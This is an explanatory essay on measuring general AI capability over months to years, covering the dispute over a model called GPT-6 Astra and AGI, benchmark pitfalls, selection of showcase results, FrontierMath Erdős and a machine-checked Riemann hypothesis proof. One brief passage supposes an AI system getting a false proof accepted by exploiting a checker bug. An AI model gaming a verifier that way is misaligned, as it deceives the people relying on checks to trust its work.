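# Measuring changes in general AI capability over six months to two years

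## The dispute over general intelligence and the terms it needs

Measuring general AI capability means finding out how much of people's mental work an AI system can do, how well it does that work, and how both change over time. *Capability* is what a model can do reliably under stated conditions, not any single thing it has produced. The systems are mostly large language models, which learn to predict text from a very large body of it. Developers then train them further to reason, write code and operate a computer. Researchers track progress by giving successive models the same test, combining many tests into one scale, finding how long a task a model can finish, and measuring how well it predicts text it has not seen. Scores from each method can rise for reasons other than ability. This problem is worst over periods of six months to two years, which many public claims about progress cover.

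The largest of those claims is that a model has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system about as capable as people at most mental work. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that at the press briefing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap", said of the arrival of AGI that "it might be about this model", and closed by welcoming the reporters to the AGI era. He left the verdict to his audience but added, "I think we're there". OpenAI's launch posts, however, listed test results and did not use the term AGI, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out.

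Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September, without qualification, that AGI had arrived. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Within hours, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. According to Fortune (2026), Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, since Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, but The Next Web rightly notes that this does not make the claim false.

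The missing definition is the more serious complaint. Huang had already declared AGI once that year, in a March interview, but there the interviewer, Lex Fridman, defined it as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang then weakened this definition, saying that the company need not last and that the odds of 100,000 such agents building an Nvidia were zero. In late August he told investors on a call that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Eleven days later he announced without qualification that AGI had arrived.

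### Level, breadth and rate

The exchange mixed three questions: how well the model does the things it can do, how broad its abilities are, and how fast either of these is changing. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. A chess engine plays better than any person but can do nothing else, so its level is very high and its breadth is close to zero. A bright school leaver has broad abilities but is far from expert in most fields. Neither description shows how much the engine or the student has improved since last year.

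Once the questions are separated, the two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. "Generational leap" is a claim about change, and Marcus accepted a good part of it on the day of release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". ARC Prize, the foundation whose puzzle-game test supplied Astra's most quoted result, went further. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation calls the model "a noticeable step-function change" but declines to claim that it is AGI. These positions are consistent because someone can judge how much a model has improved without judging whether it is AGI.

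What remains in dispute is mostly breadth, plus the place where someone draws a line and calls everything above it AGI.

### Where people draw the line

OpenAI has used two definitions of AGI. Its Charter, the company's statement of its aims, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* interprets this as requiring both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing each step. Elsewhere OpenAI speaks of systems "generally smarter than humans", and Brockman relied on this looser definition.

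Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both definitions in Information Age. She said the Charter's wording contains a value judgement about which work counts, while the looser wording leaves open which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. The second objection matters more for measurement, because it is hard to think of a test result that would contradict "generally smarter". The Charter's definition could be tested by listing occupations, comparing the system's work with people's in each, and counting those where the system does better. Astra's published results do not settle that count. Business Standard reports scores of 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows, but without human office workers' scores for comparison.

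ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, with no reference to the economy. Forrester published a staged definition in August 2025. At the first stage, "competent" AGI acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision and carries out related tasks over days. Forrester judged in September 2026 that Astra had just about reached that stage. It deserves some credit for publishing its criteria thirteen months earlier, since Huang gave none. Still, most people who hear "AGI is here" will imagine much more than a system that works in one domain under close supervision.

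Information Age reports that shortly before the release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He may well be right about the term, but dropping it does not settle what "general" means.

### Three meanings of "general"

One meaning of general intelligence is success across many tasks, and the Charter's definition uses this meaning. A tester lists kinds of work and checks the model on each, so the result depends on which kinds are listed.

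A different meaning comes from psychology. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, and they inferred a common factor behind the scores. Applied to AI, the idea is that models that are better at one kind of task, such as programming, also tend to be better at others, such as law and translation. A single model cannot be general in this sense, because the pattern exists only across a group of models or across one maker's successive releases.

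The remaining meaning is skill at learning new tasks. François Chollet, an AI researcher and a co-founder of ARC Prize, argued in 2019 that high skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, since enough practice or stored examples can produce it. On his account, a more intelligent system needs less experience to learn something unfamiliar. ARC Prize built its ARC-AGI-3 test on this idea. Each player gets a small turn-based game with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation first had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among those who finished. An AI system that finishes in fewer actions has needed less experience than the typical person.

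Suppose a company releases a model called M. Testers give it professional exams in ten fields, and it beats the average practitioner in nine. M is general by the many-tasks meaning. The testers then compare M with its predecessor from last year and with a dozen rivals. Nearly all the improvement since last year is in programming and mathematics, while law, translation and medical advice have not improved. Among the rivals, a high programming score does not predict a high legal score. M therefore shows little generality by the rise-together meaning. Finally, the testers teach M a card game that one of them has just invented. People play it sensibly after five rounds, but M needs three hundred, so it also does badly by Chollet's meaning. Another laboratory could build the reverse, a small system that learns the card game in four rounds but cannot answer questions about law or chemistry.

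In this example, nobody has made a measurement error, and two people with the same three sheets of results may still disagree about whether M is AGI.

### The case that it has arrived

According to Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra'yı duyurdu*, which relays the Guardian, Brockman thinks it is reasonable to speak of an AGI era because the models now solve mathematical problems that had been open for a century, and the same models help with the economy and ordinary life. OpenAI's examples ranged from filling in tax returns to a job search that would take a person five hours and took Astra under three minutes.

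He had earlier put the thesis in a form that is easier to test. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him in the spring of 2026 as "70 to 80% there". He expected an AGI that would still be "jagged", meaning excellent at some things and oddly poor at others, but whose weakest abilities would be good enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That claim is about a model's worst performances, but the evidence he offered in September, chiefly the century-old problems, is about its best ones, which can improve while the worst hardly change.

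The most careful version of the case, which does not depend on Astra, is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues. They assume that humans have general intelligence and ask what evidence people accept for it in one another. No single exam is decisive, and people grow more confident as the evidence gets more demanding. Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego sets out. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. It is the level of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to ask whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The second, expert tier covers gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery.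 Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models meet the first two tiers, and that the third cannot be a requirement because very few humans meet it.

The argument is strong because sceptics must either name something that ordinary people can do and the models cannot, or admit that they ask more of machines than of people. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical commentary on the piece, points out a weakness, which is that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because people have general intelligence in varying degrees, while companies and commentators mostly use "AGI" for a threshold, often one with consequences for jobs.

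The comment by Chen and colleagues appeared in February 2026, seven months before Astra. If they are right, AGI arrived before Astra, and Brockman was understating what already existed when he said "70 to 80%" in the spring. More likely, he had a higher bar in mind than they did. The enthusiasts disagree with one another about when AGI came because they set different bars for it, which is also why they disagree with Marcus.

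### The case that it has not

In his reply to Brockman, Marcus concedes that Astra is impressive but calls the robustness of its new abilities "THE key question". He expects the model to do best where a machine can check the answers and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He writes that success on ARC-AGI does not prove AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a similar prediction in Information Age, offering to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

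Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already answered the *Nature* comment at length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that tests isolate a narrow competence and strip away context, so a high score leaves it unclear whether the model has grasped something general or matched a pattern. They add that commercial pressure makes this worse, because developers train models on the tests themselves or on closely similar material. They also draw on psychology to argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they contained people, and could then sort photographs they had never seen, yet few people would credit a pigeon with flexible reasoning on that basis.

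Their best evidence is a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but people and models reached them differently. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts, even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

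The argument from inner processes is weak on its own. A system that reached people's conclusions by an alien route, and kept reaching them in every new case, would be as useful as a person and, by most definitions, as general. The argument is stronger when the different route leads to different results, as it did in the news study. The medical research that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite fits the same pattern. Models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, which is suspicious in itself, and became unstable when the testers changed the questions slightly. The critics' position therefore amounts to a prediction, which can be checked for every new model, that performance will fall when conditions differ slightly from those of the test. The studies they cite are from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show whether the prediction holds for Astra.

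Expert opinion is of limited help here. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of leading researchers thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. A year later, Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". Both are forecasts about a method, so they don't establish what a particular model can do.

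### Who moved the goalposts

Enthusiasts complain that critics who reply this way keep changing their position. Chen and colleagues describe sceptics who concede each success by a model and then predict failure at the next step. They call this view a dogma because no result could ever count against it. Forrester makes a similar charge against Marcus, saying that he helped to develop one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in a bet of his, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI.

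Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that the enthusiasts changed the term's meaning. It originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and they trace this meaning through a formal definition Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in 2007 and later work by Ben Goertzel. Since then, they argue, others have weakened it, first to good scores across a set of benchmarks and then to doing a large share of economically useful work, while the financial stakes attached to the term grew.

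The dates count against some of the charges that people changed their standards to suit the results. Marcus, by his own account, made his bet at the end of 2024, some twenty months before Astra, so he did not invent the ten tasks to escape Astra's results. Forrester can fairly complain that the bar is high, but it was high before the jump. ARC Prize likewise warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to that position in September. On the other side, OpenAI adopted the economic definition in its Charter in 2018, long before any model came near meeting it, so that definition is a poor example of a standard lowered to fit a product.

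Proposing a harder test does not by itself move the goalposts. If a critic says in 2024 that no model will solve a certain class of puzzles by 2026, and a model does, then the critic was wrong, and whether models can solve a harder class is a new question. Moving the goalposts means treating the new question as if it had been the original one. Stating in advance which result would change one's mind prevents this, and enthusiasts need to do so as much as critics.

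### The vocabulary of testing

Most arguments about a score depend on a few terms. A *model* is a trained network, a very large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. Astra is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that runs models. A *frontier model* is one at or near the best published performance at its release. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example 200 algebra problems worth one point each.

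The *harness* is the software around a model during a test. It gives the model instructions, along with the tools and memory it lacks on its own. The harness can matter as much as the model. At the same maximum effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that kept only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. *Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through better prompts, more reasoning time or repeated tries. In the notes-only harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. If a tester gives last year's model one try and this year's model ten, the newer model will seem better even if the two are equally able.

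*Saturation* is the point at which scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates models. If three models get 97, 98 and 98 out of 100, and the answer key is wrong on two questions, the scores don't show which model is best. Brockman posted on release day that ARC-AGI-3 "is now saturated". That is true with the preserved-reasoning harness, but more than a third of the possible score was still unearned with the plainer one, so whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on the test conditions.

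*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a 2023 chemistry exam is on a website with its answers, and a developer collects that website in 2025 as training text. The new model may then reproduce the published answer to question 14 without solving the problem. Testers can sometimes detect this by changing the quantities in the question and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

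These problems are worst over months to two years, because a benchmark lasts about that long. Forrester puts the best models at about 1% on ARC-AGI-3 before Astra, and says the benchmark went from "unsolvable" to solved in six months. AI changes so much over ten years that the difference is obvious without precise measurement, while over two weeks there is usually nothing to compare. Between those extremes, AI improves enough to saturate a benchmark, but the improvement is still small enough that details of how the test is run can outweigh it.

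A little arithmetic shows what happens to the scores. Let a model's odds of solving a typical task on some benchmark grow ninefold every six months, at a perfectly steady pace, starting from 1 to 81. Over two years the scores run as follows:

| Month | Odds of success | Score | Gain since last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 81 | 1% | – |
| 6 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 9 points |
| 12 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 40 points |
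| 18 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 40 points |
| 24 | 81 to 1 | 99% | 9 points |

Someone who looks only at the gains will report a breakthrough in the first year and a stall at the end of the second, even though the example assumes a constant underlying pace. The benchmark is also informative only in the middle of its range, because models of different ability get almost the same score near 1% or 99%. A comparison over two years therefore tends to begin on one benchmark and finish on another, which requires working out how a point on the first relates to a point on the second.

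## What a single impressive output can show

A success that others have checked shows that one system, with the help it had, completed one task once. It doesn't show how often the system would succeed if asked again, whether it could do other tasks of similar difficulty, how much the success cost, or how much of the work people did.

At the start of August 2026, a month before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had solved ten open problems in mathematics. The proofs came with certificates in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that this removes the need to trust the model, but that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, and that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed. It is much less clear how many problems Astra failed to solve. The blogger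 Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, says only that OpenAI had Astra try "a bunch of open math problems". He also relays a report that two other models, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces after people pointed them to the question. So part of the achievement was choosing a question that current models could answer, and people at OpenAI may have done much of that.

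An impressive output sometimes shows a different ability from the one it first seems to show. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published papers that he had missed.

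### Selection and the number of tries

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 2% of the time. In 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). In 200 tries, it is about 98%. If the developer publishes only the success, readers see what they would see from a model that succeeds every time.

This can happen without dishonesty, and even if nobody tries more than once. If fifty people each try once and one gets a remarkable answer, only that person has something to post. A reader who sees the post can't tell how many attempts were made.

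### How far one success should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can solve most problems of a certain kind when asked. For that person, the model is like one drawn at random from 1,000 models, 100 of which have the ability.

First suppose that the developer shows one success after trying as often as it liked, on whatever problems it liked. Suppose also that 95% of able models would produce such a success, and 60% of the others, which is close to the 64% chance of at least one success in fifty tries at 2% each. Out of 100 able models and 900 others, 95 and 540 would then have a success to show. The able ones are 95 out of 635, so the belief that the model is able should rise from 10% to about 15%.

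Suppose instead that an outsider fixes the task in advance and allows one attempt. The able models again succeed 95% of the time, but the others only 5%. Then 95 able models and 45 others succeed, and the belief that a successful model is able rises to about 68%.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. The result depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 1.6 for the showcase and 19 for the task fixed in advance, even if the success is identical in both cases.

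The starting point also matters. An enthusiast who began at 50% would reach 61% after the showcase and 95% after the fixed task. The gap between the enthusiast and the sceptic, initially 40 percentage points, would grow to 46 after the showcase, even though both reasoned correctly, but shrink to 27 after the fixed task. This may be part of why demonstrations do so little to settle the argument about AGI.

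### Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence

The best-known attempt to argue for generality from chosen examples is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. They did not know what its training data contained, and they did not want to rely on standard benchmarks because GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training. Instead, they took an approach closer to psychology and invented unusual tasks in many fields. For example, they asked for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language that describes figures in code. They repeated that request over about a month as the model changed, and the drawings got better. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably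 be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

Bubeck and colleagues were right to worry about contamination, and a rhyming proof is hard to explain as plain copying. But inventing new tasks does not prevent selective reporting. Most of the paper consists of single responses that the researchers chose to print, without success rates. They conceded that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. Marcus objected that outsiders could not check the claims, since OpenAI had not disclosed the training data and the researchers had tested a version unavailable to the public.

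The paper is more informative where it reports success rates. GPT-4 got only 58% of short calculations such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right with one-digit numbers. When the researchers told it to write out the intermediate steps, it got all of them right, even with numbers up to 40. They attributed such errors to GPT-4 producing text one token at a time without planning ahead, and thought a fix might require a new kind of model.

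That turned out to be too pessimistic. From late 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models no longer had difficulty with sums like these, even though they still produced one token at a time. Harder mathematics took longer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, more than a year after the Sparks paper, but by the end of 2025 models were solving problems designed for top human experts. Bubeck and colleagues were right that GPT-4's successors would be capable across many fields. However, their examples supported only the weaker claim that GPT-4 could do many unfamiliar things at least once, which is compatible with failing at single-digit arithmetic 42% of the time.

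### FrontierMath Erdős

Three years later, the research organisation Epoch AI built a test that does have a denominator. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems then unsolved on his site, picking those he thought most significant and difficult. These supply 68 conjectures, because one problem contains three and another contains two. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of work. It must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean without internet access. In the accompanying paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom argue that earlier AI solutions to open problems "fall short of a systematic study", since nobody had given every model the same problems under the same budget.

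Five models took the test. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and the other four solved none. Astra found a counterexample to problem 74 at a cost of $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups, and kept these apart from the official score. Across all attempts Astra solved five problems at least once:

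| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The last column leaves out the cost of failures. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. A headline saying that AI had disproved an Erdős conjecture for $47 would be true but very misleading.

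The repeated attempts also show that the chance of success varies greatly between problems, whereas the earlier arithmetic assumed it was the same small chance on every try. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on all ten attempts, yet all 172 attempts at the problems outside the table failed. A score of 3% therefore means that Astra can solve a few problems at these budgets and not most of them, rather than that it has a 3% chance on any given problem. Repeating an attempt at one problem helps less than the formula suggests, and trying many different problems is the better way to collect impressive results. At a 3% success rate, one attempt at each of the 652 unsolved problems would yield about 19 solutions, and probably more, since the 3% was measured on problems Bloom had picked for being hard.

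The official scores alone are also weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. If Astra and Sol were equally able and each of two solutions was equally likely to come from either model, Astra would produce both about a quarter of the time. The repeats make it much less likely that Astra's two successes were luck, but the other models had only one attempt each at those problems.

The 3% probably understates Astra's ability to find proofs, because writing a proof in Lean is itself a large job. When an OpenAI model disproved a different Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, its written argument took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had put into Lean. A model could find such an argument and still score zero because it spent its $300 before finishing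 the Lean proof.

By 29 October, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in an October release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. That is a quarter of the list in about two months, and many more than five lucky solutions. But the page does not give the number of attempts or the cost behind OpenAI's solutions, so they cannot be compared with Astra's 3%.

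### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, which he said he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros, except those at the negative even numbers, have real part one-half. Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean, about 17 million lines, without a paper. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that the files also prove the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta.

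A Lean check can mislead if the file proves a statement other than the intended one, or if the checker accepts a false step. The first is unlikely here because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months earlier as part of their work on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.

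Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every proof for false steps, and other programmers have written their own versions of it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported on the day of the release that all the files compiled, that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. Rubinstein separately obtained the same results at the University of Waterloo. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run their checks, but ordinary checking programs produced the results, and dozens of other people also compiled the files.

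An AI system could still get a false proof accepted by exploiting a bug in the checker. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found a spate of such bugs in 2026, though he had not seen an agent try to exploit one unless someone asked it to. He had just built a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the result, and a further machine check would probably add little.

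People's understanding of the proof is far behind. On 25 November Anthropic researchers published a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked it the next day and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Claude wrote all of the code with direction and suggestions from people, and no mathematician had yet read it through, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation for human readers still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Before awarding its $1 million prize for the problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

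#### What Alpöge did

The main evidence on how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is Alpöge's own account, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* gives a plain version of it. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Its key step uses a calculus technique that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. He says he replaced that step with a chain of transformations whose length Claude determined. He credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end, where it "far outpaced" him, and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out.

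So a professional number theorist chose the problem and found the line of attack, and Claude supplied technical mastery that he lacked. Nobody knows how far Claude would have got without him, or with a less able partner. The announcement did not say which version of Claude he used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) writes that Alpöge has been better than perhaps anyone at getting new theorems out of AI. He suspects this is partly skill and partly access to better models and more computing, but cannot tell how much is due to each. He also agreed with a reader that his initial comparison of Alpöge to someone taking a book off a shelf gave Alpöge too little credit.

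#### What the proof is evidence of

The usual objection about selection is much weaker for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says one could reasonably ask whether earlier results were just AI solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He says the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He had used it that way himself in December 2024, as his example of alarming news.

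Even when a target is named, there may have been any number of attempts at it. Anthropic had previously asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and Claude failed, though it produced a lesser result along the way. Other companies may also have failed without saying so. The number of attempts matters little in this case, because mathematicians had been failing at the problem for 167 years and a weak system would probably not stumble on a proof even in fifty thousand tries. The proof is very strong evidence that Claude and an expert can together do mathematics at the highest level.

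The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also surprised forecasters. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* cites superforecasters who gave a 10% chance that another problem on the Clay Institute's list would be solved by the end of the year. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the hypothesis around 2035. Mowshowitz rightly points out that anyone who expected one in 2026 has little reason to change their mind now.

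The same arithmetic applies to the separate question of whether the proof is evidence of general intelligence. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a broadly capable system had a 30% chance of helping to produce this proof within the year, and that a system brilliant at mathematics but poor at much else had a 25% chance. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the system was the broad kind and a 90% chance that it was the narrow kind should raise the 10% to about 12% after hearing the news. The proof rules out a system that is weak at mathematics, but it barely helps distinguish between these two. Understanding AI raises the possibility of a narrow system, describing models that could solve the hardest mathematical problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. In his newsletter the following week, Mowshowitz wrote that AI systems remained "remarkably bad" at writing.

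### The argument from a single failure

Critics select their examples too. A model that answers correctly 98% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 questions, and with millions of people using these models, someone will always have an absurd answer to post. Suppose a person thinks a model is equally likely to be 98% accurate or unreliable, and an unreliable model is certain to make a mistake in 50 questions. If a critic asks 50 questions and posts the worst mistake, the probability the person gives to the model being 98% accurate should fall only from 50% to 39%.

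A model can also fail for many reasons other than lack of ability. It may have lacked a tool or run out of budget, or the question may have hit an odd weakness. In 2024, many people shared examples of leading chatbots miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so the mistake showed a real weakness with spelling. But it was poor evidence about whether the models could write a program, even one that counts letters.

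In FrontierMath Erdős, Astra proved problem 548 in one attempt out of three, so someone who tried it once would probably have seen it fail and might have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem. Epoch AI suggests that a later model's failure on a problem an earlier one solved is presumably a sign of weaker mathematical ability. That seems right for problem 74, which Astra solved in all six attempts, but a model exactly as good as Astra would fail on problem 548 about two times in three.

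Failures are much stronger evidence when they recur after testers have changed the wording, supplied the right tools and allowed enough time. Their importance also depends on the claim being tested. One mistake shows that a model is not perfectly reliable, which may be enough to rule it out for running a chemical plant without supervision. Brockman's claim that even an AGI's weakest abilities would be good enough is about error rates across many tasks, so a single error cannot refute it, nor can a single proof establish it.

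### When one case is enough

One success is enough to disprove a claim that no AI system can ever do a certain thing, just as Astra's single counterexample disproved the conjecture in problem 74. The number of failed attempts and the cost don't matter, as long as the result is correct and the system produced it in the way the claim ruled out. GPT-5's ten "solutions" of October 2025 would have failed the second condition, because it found them in other people's papers.

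Whether a single result disproves a claim about AI can depend on how the claim is worded. Mowshowitz quotes Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's leading mathematicians, who said 35 days before Alpöge's announcement that the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI". If he meant that nobody could prove it with the AI of 2026, he was wrong. If he meant that AI could not do it alone, the November proof does not contradict him, because Alpöge found the approach. He could also reply that the unnamed version of Claude was better than anything he had been able to use.

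Astra's two solutions in the official FrontierMath Erdős run are far less well known than the Riemann proof, but they are better evidence that AI can settle a significant open problem without a mathematician's help. Bloom chose the problems and Epoch AI built the software around the model, but Astra worked alone once an attempt had started.

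## Giving the same test again

Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős describes one model at one time. The simplest way to measure change is to give an older and a newer model the same test and subtract the older model's score from the newer one's. Epoch AI has done this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 31% of them right, and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, got 85%.

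The difference between two models' scores measures a change in capability only if everything else about the test stayed the same. Both models need the same questions, the same harness and the same budget for reasoning and retries, and neither may have seen the answers in training. These conditions are easy to break. Epoch AI's table lists four GPQA Diamond scores for the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from 67% to 79%, presumably because the model had different amounts of reasoning time. If a successor scored 80%, the improvement would be anywhere from 1 to 13 points, depending on which score was the baseline.

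### How large a difference has to be

Part of any score is luck, because the questions on a test are a small selection from those its makers could have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random draw from that larger pool. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). This is roughly the typical gap between the score and the share the model would get right across the whole pool.

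The current version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's original FrontierMath benchmark, has 43 problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/43), or 7.6 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(7.6² + 7.6²), or about 10.8 points. By the usual convention, a difference counts as more than luck if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 21 points in this case. On a test with 500 questions, the threshold is about 6 points.

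Comparing the models question by question narrows this margin. Suppose the older model solves 18 of the 43 problems and the newer one 25, a difference of 16 percentage points. Judging by the totals alone, the difference could be luck. Now suppose both models solved the same 17 problems, the newer model alone solved another 8, and the older model alone solved 1. Only those nine problems help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 would happen about 4% of the time, so the newer model is probably better.

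Miller's general formula for the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. If r is 0.5, the difference needed on 43 problems falls from 21 points to about 15. This reduction requires no extra questions, but it does require each model's result on every question.

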